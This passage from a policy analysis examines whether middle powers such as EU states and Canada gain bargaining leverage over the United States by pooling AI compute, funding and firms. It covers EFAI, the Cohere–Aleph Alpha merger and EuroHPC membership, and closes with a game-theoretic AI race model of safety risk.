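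The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. Super Express attributes the whole €800 million to AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. Libnanews names both among the founding partners and reports that the announcement gives neither each company's share nor the amount of cash. Even if the €800 million were all cash, it would come to €160 million a year, enough for several hundred well-paid researchers but not for a large data centre.

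The seven states may add up to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 GPUs running without a pause:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

That is a little under half of JUPITER, and about 0.4% of the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan. It is close to the EU's entire share of JUPITER's time, which scientists in other fields also want. At the $1.50 per GPU-hour that Tan and colleagues assumed for their trial, five years of this computing would be worth $750 million, almost as much as the private commitments.

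But the states have not promised these hours. Libnanews and Super Express both report that the states are still studying the contribution, and the launch document does not list the machines or divide the hours among countries. Libnanews points out that the value of the hours will depend on whether researchers can use enough processors together for the most demanding experiments. A thousand GPUs in each of eleven countries would be much less useful for a big training run than 11,400 in one hall, even though the totals are nearly the same.

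AMD, one of the laboratory's founders, brings computing power and skilled engineers, and it benefits when researchers write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. But AMD is subject to American law. If the US government restricted its exports or services, the laboratory could lose its supply of new chips and part of its private support.

The organisers expect to name more contributors in the second quarter of 2027, when operations are due to start. Before then they have to appoint a director, set up the consortium and the company, and reserve the computing time.

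### The bet on new methods

EFAI's founders want it to research models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation, and tools that speed up science, rather than build a larger chatbot. A model of the physical world predicts what will happen in a scene after an action, for example whether a stack of boxes will fall if a robot pulls one out. Such models could be useful in robotics and manufacturing, where Europe has strong companies and many potential customers.

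The main argument for this choice is cost. The Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to carry out frontier training from 2027. EFAI's private funding over five years would not pay for one such run a year. The same resources could support many experiments on new methods, because early tests of an idea can be small. With 100 million GPU-hours, the laboratory could run a hundred experiments a year of a million GPU-hours each, about a sixth the size of Apertus's final training run.

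A public laboratory could also fill a gap in AI research. Universities rarely have enough computing power to test ideas beyond a small scale, and investors avoid research that may take ten years to pay off. The Centre for Future Generations argues that a non-profit can take risks on unfamiliar methods that profit-driven companies would avoid. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the next AI breakthroughs should be made in Europe as well as used there.

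Any breakthrough would still have to be tested at scale, because methods that work in small experiments often fail in larger ones. The American companies have far more chips for these tests, which is partly why Leicht called research of this kind a long shot. EFAI's promise of open science makes the problem worse, because anyone could use its published results. For example, OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017.

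The founders have not yet decided how to license the laboratory's results, models and parameters. They hope it will produce new companies, which may want to keep their methods secret. Publishing everything would mean the leaders could benefit as much as the laboratory's members, but if it keeps the best work for member companies, it gives up part of its scientific purpose and perhaps loses some of the researchers who would join for the freedom to publish.

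EFAI would also face better-funded competitors in its chosen subjects. Google DeepMind already builds models of the physical world. Reinforcement learning and agents, which were priorities of the earlier initiative, are central to the leading companies' current products. EFAI might still find something these companies have missed, since a laboratory without customers can spend years on an idea that looks unpromising.

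EFAI offers nothing in the next few years to a hospital or bank that lost access to an American model in June 2026. Existing open models could help sooner, as could the EUROPA model if it turns out to be good enough. The laboratory is a sensible way to spend several hundred million euros on research, but it would be a poor substitute for a fallback model or a secure supply of chips.

European leaders may intend for companies to work on today's models while EFAI works on what comes next. At the same Paris summit, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for the latest generation of models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. Von der Leyen said there that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Her argument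 applies most directly to chips and frontier models, which are outside the programme of EFAI, the laboratory she helped launch.

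## Canada's route: a company merger, a state shareholding and entry into EuroHPC

Canada is pooling AI resources with Europe mainly through a company and an existing institution. Its best-known AI developer, Cohere, is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, the federal government is buying shares in Cohere, and Canada joined EuroHPC on 30 October 2026. Canadians can already apply for time on Europe's computers, whereas EFAI still has to appoint a director. But the sums are far too small to pay for a frontier model, and Canada has gained few firm rights over the company or the computers.

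### The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Cohere sells AI systems to businesses and governments that want to control where their data is stored and who can see it. The company claims 300 customers, including the bank RBC and the German submarine maker TKMS, according to Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*.

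On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a strategic partnership, as Goldman reported in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (2026). Aleph Alpha gives Cohere a base in Germany, but its most valuable contribution may be the backing of its shareholder the Schwarz Group, a German retail group. Schwarz promised US$600 million in future financing and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round. Schwarz's technology arm is also a founding partner of EFAI, so the group is helping to pay for both projects.

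The partnership has since become close to a takeover. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit wrote in October that Cohere was "effectively acquiring" Aleph Alpha. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the companies promised the merged firm would be "anchored in" both countries. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) says the deal was in its final stages on 29 October but had not closed. Head Topics dates the merger to September, which is probably a mistake.

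Governments had done some of the preparation. In December 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed two agreements with the EU, on AI and on digital credentials, and announced a "digital alliance" with Germany (Osman 2025, *Canada signs deals to join forces with EU on AI*). The alliance covers language models, but the accompanying joint call for proposals was for quantum technology, according to Academica's *Canada, Germany announce Canada-Germany Digital Alliance*. The two companies have taken the largest joint step on language models so far.

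A merger avoids some of the problems of a shared laboratory. The new firm will have one management, whereas Airbus took three decades to bring its factories under one. It also already has paying customers who can tell it what they need. But a company has to serve its shareholders, so it may drop work that a government considers important if nobody will pay for it.

### What Canada gets for its money

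On 29 October, the first day of the Canada–EU summit in Montreal, Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake* calls it probably the largest equity commitment a Canadian government has ever made to a technology company. Ottawa had already promised Cohere up to C$240 million in 2024 to expand its computing capacity.

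The money is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, which Schwarz leads and which also includes Nvidia and the Canadian telecoms company Bell. Rieger reports that only the first part of the round has closed, and that it values Cohere at nearly C$36 billion, including the new money. The government has not disclosed what share it will own. If it invests the full amount at that valuation, it will have about 4.4%:

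C$1.6 billion ÷ C$36 billion ≈ 4.4%

Solomon told BetaKit that the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". A holding of 4.4% does not normally give a shareholder control, so the government's influence will depend on what else Cohere has agreed to. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists these commitments:

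- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships in Canada, and opportunities for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Nothing on this list gives the Canadian government a vote on what Cohere builds, whom it sells to or whether it sells itself. A foreign company could buy most of Cohere's shares and still keep the headquarters in Toronto. The list also does not guarantee the government computing time or a copy of Cohere's models, which would be useful if foreign suppliers cut Canada off.

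The government will invest in stages, which gives it more leverage. Cohere has to report regularly on jobs and spending in Canada, and Ottawa could presumably hold back a later payment if the company broke its promises, though that leverage ends with the last payment. Staged payments protect taxpayers better than the upfront commitment Leicht wanted for his pooled laboratory, but they tie the partners together less.

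Carney presents the investment as a way to give Canadians a choice. He said Canada would not wait for others to decide the future of AI, and that sovereignty now depends on being able to build, adopt and govern it "on our own terms". He also called the merger with Aleph Alpha a concrete example of what Canada and Europe can build together. The government describes its stake as a commercial investment and wants the public to share in Cohere's profits. The aims of sovereignty and profit could conflict, for instance if an American company offered a high price for Cohere.

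### How far Cohere is from the frontier

At the announcement, Gomez described Cohere as one of very few companies building frontier AI on a global scale, and as the largest AI company outside the United States and China. But Schwab and colleagues place it below the frontier, and Goldman writes that it has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Canadian government argues that its money will allow Cohere to develop "far more advanced models", which implies that the present ones are not good enough.

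The new money will not close the gap. The whole C$7 billion round is worth US$5 billion at C$1.40 to the US dollar, enough to cover four months of the rent that Anthropic pays for the Colossus cluster. Cohere has promised to spend about US$1.2 billion on computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, roughly one month of that rent. At the price per chip implied by the EU's gigafactory plans, that US$1.2 billion would buy about 20,000 chips, somewhat fewer than JUPITER has.

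Cohere has a better chance with customers who care more about control than about having the most capable model. Sean Mullin of Toronto's Munk School told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that Cohere would not replace the American giants but that Canada and Europe needed options. An American order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would not have applied to a Canadian developer's models, so a bank or ministry that used Cohere's models could have kept using them. The same customers could also use an open-weight model, perhaps a stronger one, but Cohere offers them support when something goes wrong.

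Cohere would still depend on American suppliers for new chips, as the Blueprint's partnership would. Nvidia has invested in Cohere and so has a reason to want it to succeed, but Nvidia has to obey American export rules.

### Access to Europe's supercomputers

At the Montreal summit, Canada became EuroHPC's 39th participating state. Commission vice-president Virkkunen had earlier said that the EU wanted Canada to be the first offshore country to join, according to The Logic. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER and the other European machines. Canada's highest-ranked machine is 95th on the TOP500 list, 90 places below JUPITER, Clubic reports in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*.

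How much computing time Canadians would get is uncertain because applicants compete for it. If applicants from each of the 39 states won an equal share of the EU's 105 million GPU-hours a year on JUPITER, Canadians would get 2.7 million, less than half of what Apertus needed for its final training run. They may do better than that, since Canada has many more AI researchers than most of the other members. But even the whole machine would not be enough to train a frontier model. The European Commission acknowledged in a proposal to the Council of the European Union that AI factories with up to 25,000 processors are only good enough for "middle-range" models.

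Canada pays for its membership at least partly through Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that helps fund EuroHPC. Canada has been associated with one part of Horizon Europe since 2024. Agence Europe (2024) published the yearly contributions, and the *Agreement between the European Union, of the one part, and Canada* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) adds a participation fee that rises each year.

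| Year | Contribution | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €16.1 million | 2% | €16.4 million |
| 2025 | €21.4 million | 2.5% | €21.9 million |
| 2026 | €26.8 million | 3% | €27.6 million |
| 2027 | €32.1 million | 4% | €33.4 million |
| **All four years** | **€96.4 million** | | **€99.3 million** |

The four-year total is about a fifth of what JUPITER cost, and it also allows Canadians to compete for research grants. That is a good price for Canada, but it may not last, because the fixed amounts are an exception that ends in 2027. Under the agreement's general rule, Canada pays a share of a programme's EU funding equal to the ratio of its GDP to the EU's, plus the fee. If Canada's GDP were a tenth of the EU's and the EU spent €1 billion a year on a programme, Canada would owe €100 million a year plus a 4% fee of €4 million. The two sides can agree on adjustments, and they have only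 just decided to start negotiating Canada's place in the next Horizon Europe.

Canada also has less say than an EU member. Its representatives can attend the committees that help the Commission run the programmes, but they must leave before a vote. Canada should have more influence in EuroHPC itself, whose governing board consists of the Commission and the 39 participating states, according to OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* (2026).

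The EU can limit Canada's participation in research that touches on the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy, or security", and officials could easily apply those words to advanced AI. Canada's EuroHPC membership may also depend on the Horizon talks, because the draft EuroHPC statutes (Council of the European Union, 2021) opened membership to countries associated with certain EU programmes, provided they contributed. If the talks failed, Canada might need another legal basis for staying.

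Canada's rights in the planned gigafactories are similarly limited. Clubic reports that users from all participating states, including Canada, will have access to them. But the proposed law that EU Monitor reproduces requires a gigafactory's host organisation to be established in an EU member state. Under that text, Canada could not host one, even though it has abundant energy, one of the main things a gigafactory needs.

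### The Canadian supercomputer and the other agreements

Canada is also planning its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme. That is slightly more than JUPITER cost, though the programme may have to cover more than the machine. The government expects to choose the lead institution or consortium in early 2027. Solomon told BetaKit that he was open to making the finished machine part of the European network.

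Joining the two would turn Canada from a user of Europe's computers into a contributor and give European researchers something in return for sharing JUPITER. It would also raise the question of who gets priority when Canadian and European projects need the same chips. Solomon has only said he is open to the idea, and the machine doesn't exist yet.

Canada's data connection to Europe is also a weakness. About 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, so a researcher in Toronto may well reach JUPITER over American networks. Canada and the EU agreed to take the first steps towards a direct data cable.

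They also finished the main negotiations on a digital trade agreement, less than eight months after talks began in March. The agreement is meant to prevent unjustified restrictions on data flows between the two markets, which should make it easier for a company like Cohere to serve customers in both. In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders promise joint work on the technologies behind AI, from cloud and computing infrastructure to data and models, but set no budget for a shared model.

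The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) says Canada is on course to become the EU's "first Associate Member". The joint statement does not use the term, and Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future* (2026) reports that Germany led the effort to remove it. The leaders instead plan to define an "ever-closer association" by their 2027 summit, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*.

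### The aim and the follow-up to Davos

David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, says Canada does not want to rely on the large American cloud companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes a trade-off between control and cost. Computers that Canada owns are harder for foreigners to restrict, but they are likely to be smaller and more expensive than rented ones, and the money spent on them is not available to help Canadian firms adopt AI. Lametti says the real digital divide is between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one. Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing power.

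Leicht considers shared computing one of the most obvious short-term steps for middle powers but expects it to have little effect on American dominance. In TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026), he says that as long as the United States builds clusters that draw a gigawatt, no cooperation will help unless it leads to massive construction. He is clearly right if the aim is to match American capability. Canada's stated aim is narrower, and access to JUPITER is a real improvement for a university group that needs a few hundred chips for a month.

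The digital trade talks, the Cohere merger and Canada's entry into EuroHPC followed Carney's speech at Davos fairly quickly for agreements of this kind. Some of what he announced in Montreal built on earlier work, since Canada joined Horizon Europe in 2024 and signed its AI agreement with the EU a month before the speech. But Carney had called on middle powers in general to act together, and the summit's agreements were between Canada and the EU alone. They did not include Japan, South Korea or Australia, which hold much of the technology and energy that a larger pool would need. Two weeks after the summit, all three signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States.

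## Whether pooling gets middle powers better terms

How much a pool would improve middle powers' terms with Washington depends on what it could do by itself, what it costs, and whether its members stay together.

### How much a better fallback is worth

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational parties might divide the gains from a deal. When they can split the gains in any proportion, the rule gives each side what it would get without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

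In an invented example, a joint AI project between the leader and five middle powers would be worth 100. The leader could make 70 without them, and the five could make 10 in total if each acted separately. Agreement therefore adds 100 − 70 − 10 = 20. If the leader and the five as a group split that gain equally, the leader gets 80 and the five get 20 in total.

Now suppose the five could make 20 together by pooling their resources. Agreement then adds only 10, and the five get 20 + 5 = 25. Their fallback has improved by 10 but their share by only 5, because a better fallback leaves less to gain from the deal. Pooling therefore makes them better off only if it uses up less than 5.

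| Situation | Leader's outside option | The five's outside option | What agreement adds | What the five get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Pool | 70 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Pool that also weakens the leader's position | 64 | 20 | 16 | 28 |
| Pool strong enough to go its own way | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In the third row, the pool might have taken some of the leader's customers or withheld something the leader needs. In the last row, the outside options add up to 100, and at that total or higher, no joint project is worth having.

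The five may already have a decent fallback without pooling. If free Chinese models let them make 17 separately, they would get 23.5, and a pool worth 20 would raise that by only 1.5. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment call the gap between the best models and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A wide gap makes a competitive pooled model more useful in bargaining, but also harder to build.

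Nash's rule assumes both sides are equally able to wait. A government that needs a model for cyber-defence probably can't wait as long as Washington can, so the five might get only a quarter of the value an agreement adds. They would then get 15 without a pool and 22.5 with one. Pooling is worth more to weak bargainers because they get little beyond their fallback.

Pooling is also worth more if the deal might collapse. Without a deal, the five keep the whole improvement of 10 in their fallback. If they think the chance of collapse is even, pooling is worth 7.5 to them on average, instead of the 5 it is worth when a deal is certain. Since the cut-off of June 2026, allied governments have had reason to think a collapse is more likely than they once thought.

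No government can measure these quantities for real countries, but the example still counts against the common argument that pooling must be worthwhile because it strengthens its members' bargaining position. A pool that adds 10 to the fallback and costs 6 is a bad investment for states that are confident of making a deal and keeping it.

### How the leader could break the pool

If the five share their 25 equally, each gets 5. The leader can offer one of them 6 to leave. If the pool then falls apart and the other four have to accept the 4 each they would have had without it, the leader pays 6 + 16 = 22 instead of 25. It could offer almost 9 and still pay less than 25. A member that expects someone else to leave will also want to go first, because the first to leave gets 6 and the rest get 4.

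Leicht writes that the United States could offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse.

The standard test of stability in coalitional game theory is whether a division of the gains is in the "core", meaning that no group of players could do better by leaving to work among themselves. If each middle power adds 6 to the value of a project with the leader, the leader and one defector could make 76 between them. They already get 80, so the division passes the test. The leader's bribe still works, because it breaks up the pool and lets the leader offer the remaining four members less. Members therefore need rules against leaving even if they are all content with their shares.

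The theory also explains why some states might prefer to bargain alone. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in the 1970s that separate parties can lose by merging if a deal needs each one's consent. Suppose the leader needed all five middle powers and dealt with each separately. Each of the six parties would get a sixth of the 20 that agreement adds. The five would therefore get about 16.7 on top of their 10, or 26.7 in total, which is more than they would get by pooling. Pooling helps countries that the leader could replace, and few middle powers are indispensable to American AI. The Netherlands may be indispensable because it has ASML, so an equal share would probably not be enough to make it join.

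Several devices could hold members together, and they work in different ways.

- Money that no member can withdraw protects those who stay. If the project keeps the defector's contribution and can carry on, the leader gets little for its bribe. But this money doesn't make anyone stay, because the member has lost it either way.
- Shared ownership gives a member something to lose. If leaving means forfeiting a stake worth 4, the leader has to offer at least 9, and at that price the bribe no longer pays.
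- Penalties do the same through a contract, as long as members can enforce them against a government that has the United States behind it.

Leicht would use the first two and have members commit most of the resources at the start. Brookings prefers to give members access to shared computers, models and each other's public contracts only while they contribute. They could still work with American or Chinese firms, but could not divert shared assets to them. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single government could block them to extract concessions. These terms are easier to accept than Leicht's, but a member could leave before the benefits arrived and lose little.

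Airbus survived Britain's withdrawal in 1969, but a frontier AI laboratory might find it harder to recover if it lost a main funder halfway through a four-year construction programme.

These devices work only after a state has joined the pool, and the events of 2026 suggest that the leader may be able to win states over before then. Britain spent the weekend after the June order seeking restored access for itself. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, according to Brookings, but the EU joined at the end of the month.

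Washington has also considered discouraging its partners from joining other AI initiatives. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The draft described Pax Silica as a commitment they could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. By October the department was saying publicly that trusted partners could not also take a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Seven EU states still launched EFAI in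 December.

### Substitutes, plans and supplies

Middle powers can get leverage over the leader from three sources: a working substitute for its product, a credible plan to build one, or control of supplies it needs. Proposals for pooling often don't distinguish between them. A substitute improves the middle powers' outside option, meaning what they would have without a deal. A plan can do the same before they have spent much, if the leader believes they will carry it out. Control of supplies worsens the leader's outside option.

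A plan to build the pool can be worth more than the finished pool if the leader believes it. Suppose the pool in the example would cost 4 to build. If the five build it first, they get 25, or 21 after the cost. If they only plan it, and the leader is certain that they would build it if the talks failed, their outside option is 20 − 4 = 16. Agreement then adds 14, and they get half of that, for a total of 23, without spending anything. The advantage disappears if the leader sees only a one-in-three chance that they would build. Their outside option is then worth 12, and they get 21, the same as if they had built the pool.

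| Case | What the weaker side had | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1971 | Telephone networks the United States needed, and some prospect of regional satellites | A smaller American vote and an independent manager |
| Symphonie's launches, 1968–74 | A failing rocket, and nothing the United States needed in return | Restrictions on commercial use |
| Airbus, 1992 | A working substitute | Limits on subsidies on both sides |
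| Galileo, 2004 | A funded plan whose signals would have hampered American jamming | Acceptance of a second system and a shared civilian signal |
| Apertus and Cohere, 2025–26 | Working models well below the frontier | No visible change in American terms |
| Gigafactories and EFAI, 2026 | Plans for computers and research, but not for a frontier model | No visible change in American terms |

Galileo is the best precedent for getting concessions with a plan, but it had two strengths that the current AI projects lack. Europe could build the satellites without American permission, and the United States would have been worse off if it had ignored them. A pooled laboratory would need American chips, so Washington could stop the plan instead of offering concessions to change it. Leicht's version therefore needs its coercion shield, which uses control of supplies to protect a substitute while members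 build it.

The gigafactories and EFAI began in the past two years, so it is too early to expect much from them. But even if they succeed completely, they will not give their members a substitute like Airbus.

### The test of ASML

The Netherlands has the strongest supply position of any middle power, and it came under American pressure in 2026. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress on 2 April. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chip equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the United States could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML would also have to stop servicing the older deep-ultraviolet machines it has already sold to China.

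ASML made 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its finance chief warned that a complete ban on servicing could cut total revenue by 14–15%. The Dutch government rejected the US MATCH Act and said export controls must remain a national decision.

The Dutch position looks defensive. The government is trying to preserve ASML's sales to China and, as far as accounts of the dispute show, has not asked for access to American models in return for its cooperation. It also yielded to heavy American pressure in 2019, when it blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* notes that it has restricted exports repeatedly since. A supply lowers the leader's outside option only if the leader expects to lose it, and the Dutch have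 given Washington little reason to expect that.

This is only a partial test of supply leverage, because the Netherlands has mostly acted alone. But in November its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Dutch government would consider countermeasures with the EU if the bill passed. Ma writes for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which has an interest in emphasising such quarrels, but the account rests on Western news agencies. If Congress drops the bill after joint European resistance, that would be some evidence that a coalition can protect a chokepoint, though using it to win new rights would be harder.

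Supply leverage can also weaken when a country uses it. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own producers. ASML's machines are much harder to replace than chemicals, so Dutch leverage should last longer.

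### ECFR's club and Brookings' selective pooling

ECFR wants the EU to lead a club of middle powers that might include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The club's first priority would be guaranteed access to frontier AI. Members would do joint research on new approaches and share computers. Partners could use the EU's gigafactories if they contributed money and gave the EU time on their own machines. Cooperation on regulation would come later, if at all, because ECFR thinks most middle powers currently care more about innovation than regulation.

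In the bargaining example, the club would give the five a better fallback and spread the cost. But shared machines and new research would not provide a frontier model for years, so the club would offer little protection when its members most needed access. Canada's entry into EuroHPC is close to the kind of exchange ECFR had in mind. However, all seven founders of EFAI are EU states, and all of ECFR's non-EU candidates except Canada signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Those signatories could still join a club unless Washington enforces the exclusivity it has talked about.

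Brookings recommends pooling only where control matters more than price, for example in hospitals, power grids, railways and defence. Regulators there may refuse to let a Chinese supplier run critical equipment, however low its price. A pool would then no longer compete with a free alternative, so each euro spent on selective pooling should improve the middle powers' fallback more than a euro spent on another general-purpose chatbot.

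Brookings proposes creating the market through public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories over several years. Long-term contracts would also help to hold the coalition together, because if a government left, its companies would lose their foreign customers. World trade rules limit how far governments can favour coalition suppliers, though Brookings thinks that exceptions for security would allow some preference.

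Although the plan is selective, Brookings expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is comparable to Leicht's estimate for a frontier laboratory. Governments already spend part of this money on public services, so the extra cost would be lower. But no group of governments has made the binding commitments that the plan depends on. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add criteria other than price to public purchasing, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change much.

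Brookings also says that middle powers should not use their chokepoints to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. The Japanese–Korean case supports this caution, but the MATCH Act suggests that restraint does not prevent confrontation. If the coalition rules out withholding supplies, it gives up the chance to worsen the leader's outside option and can only improve its own.

### Alignment, hedging and small coalitions

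The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging between suppliers. The comparison between aligning and sharing sovereignty is the most relevant to pooling.

Aligning with a leader is quick and saves a country the cost of building its own systems. The country accepts the 20 in the example and tries to get a little more by being useful. The United Arab Emirates is the usual success story, because its money and energy helped it become a partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates had to work hard just to get permission to import the chips and could not ask for much more. The June order then covered Emirati users along with everyone else.

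Pooling makes it harder for a leader to isolate one country, but only if members act together under pressure. Smaller groups should find that easier than the whole EU would, but they also have less to offer, so there is a trade-off between a pool's size and its unity.

A middle power can also improve its outside option on its own, by hedging between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's organisation, and signed an investment deal of up to $10 billion involving Nvidia while Chinese investment reached a record. Its minerals and cheap electricity may explain much of this, but being courted by both powers probably helps. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even American allies should be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them the AI they need for national security. If they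 did, the United States would lose allies as well as customers, so the threat could change both sides' outside options at once. But it works only if Washington believes it. Japan, Poland and others that rely on American protection would struggle to make it credible, and would take a large risk by carrying it out.

Liu, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, proposes small coalitions instead of self-reliance or submission. Each country would supply something the others need, so that no member could easily coerce the rest. Her example is photonics, the use of light to move data between chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts. Such a coalition would be much cheaper than a pooled laboratory because the companies already exist.

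Its effect on bargaining is less clear. If the chain includes an American firm, a rupture would hurt both sides, which might discourage Washington from starting one. But if a rupture happened anyway, the chain would not give the other members an AI model. European support for the Dutch over the MATCH Act partly resembles Liu's idea, since a few governments came together around one valuable asset. But they did so after the threat appeared, whereas Liu wants countries to build these coalitions into their strategies beforehand.

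### Negotiated access

Leicht prefers that countries trade computing capacity for access to models. He told 80,000 Hours that a country could offer an American laboratory a site that could have a gigawatt of data-centre capacity running within one to two years. In return, the laboratory would promise that country its models on the same terms as the American commercial market. Because the laboratories are short of capacity, a country with land and power has another form of control over supplies, which it could use without finding partners first.

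He would sign with companies instead of the US government, because Washington tends to bring other matters into the talks. In December 2025, he said, it brought food safety standards into negotiations over its technology agreement with Britain. A company that had invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on the country where it invested.

The events of June 2026 are a hard test for this idea. Winter-Levy and his co-authors note that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order. The company wanted to serve them but could not. Leicht replies that the loss of Fable did not break the parity he has in mind, because Americans lost it too. That is correct, but equal treatment is little comfort to an ally that has lost its models. Mythos fits his argument less well, because American organisations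 got it back first. He accepts that data centres alone would not secure access to such restricted models, which would also require shared security standards.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Dean Ball (2026) further support his approach by arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In the bargaining example, better use of the models makes the joint project more valuable. If it were worth 120 instead of 100, the five would get 30 without a pool, compared with 25 from pooling.

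Caffarra objects that closer integration with American laboratories would lead to further capture. Suppose, in the example, that the five build their hospitals and factories around American models until they can no longer manage without them, and their fallback drops from 10 to zero. They would then get 25 instead of 30, and nothing if the leader cut them off. Governments that follow Leicht's advice therefore have a reason to pay for a modest pool as well. If shared machines for running open-weight models kept the fallback at 10, they would be worth buying at any price below 5, even if nobody ever had to use them.

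## Whether a third bloc makes worldwide agreement harder

A pool that bargained well with Washington could still make it harder to reach a worldwide agreement on AI. An agreement to limit how fast developers build more capable systems would need the consent of every government with a developer at the frontier, currently the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues expect a multinational project to strengthen the case for international cooperation, but in an early, simple model of AI races, adding a competitor can increase the danger.

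### Why more racers can mean more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

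Teams also have a degree of enmity, e, toward each other. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more than a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly improves its chance of winning, by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of rivals. In return, it accepts a higher chance of disaster if it wins. But with n equally placed teams, it wins only one time in n, so each team has less to lose from its own carelessness as the number of teams grows. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), which gives this risk of disaster:

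risk = 1 − µ/(e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. The table sets µ at 1, so the most skilled possible team leads the least skilled by as much as a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |
| 7 | 86% | 71% |

In the model, a pool raises the risk much more if the teams are countries than if they are companies. If they are countries, the pool would be the third team and would raise the risk by 17 points at full enmity and by 33 points at half enmity. If they are companies and six are already racing, a pooled laboratory would be the seventh and would add two to five points.

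It also has an exception when each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. In this version, only teams with little skill take risks, and such a team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one.

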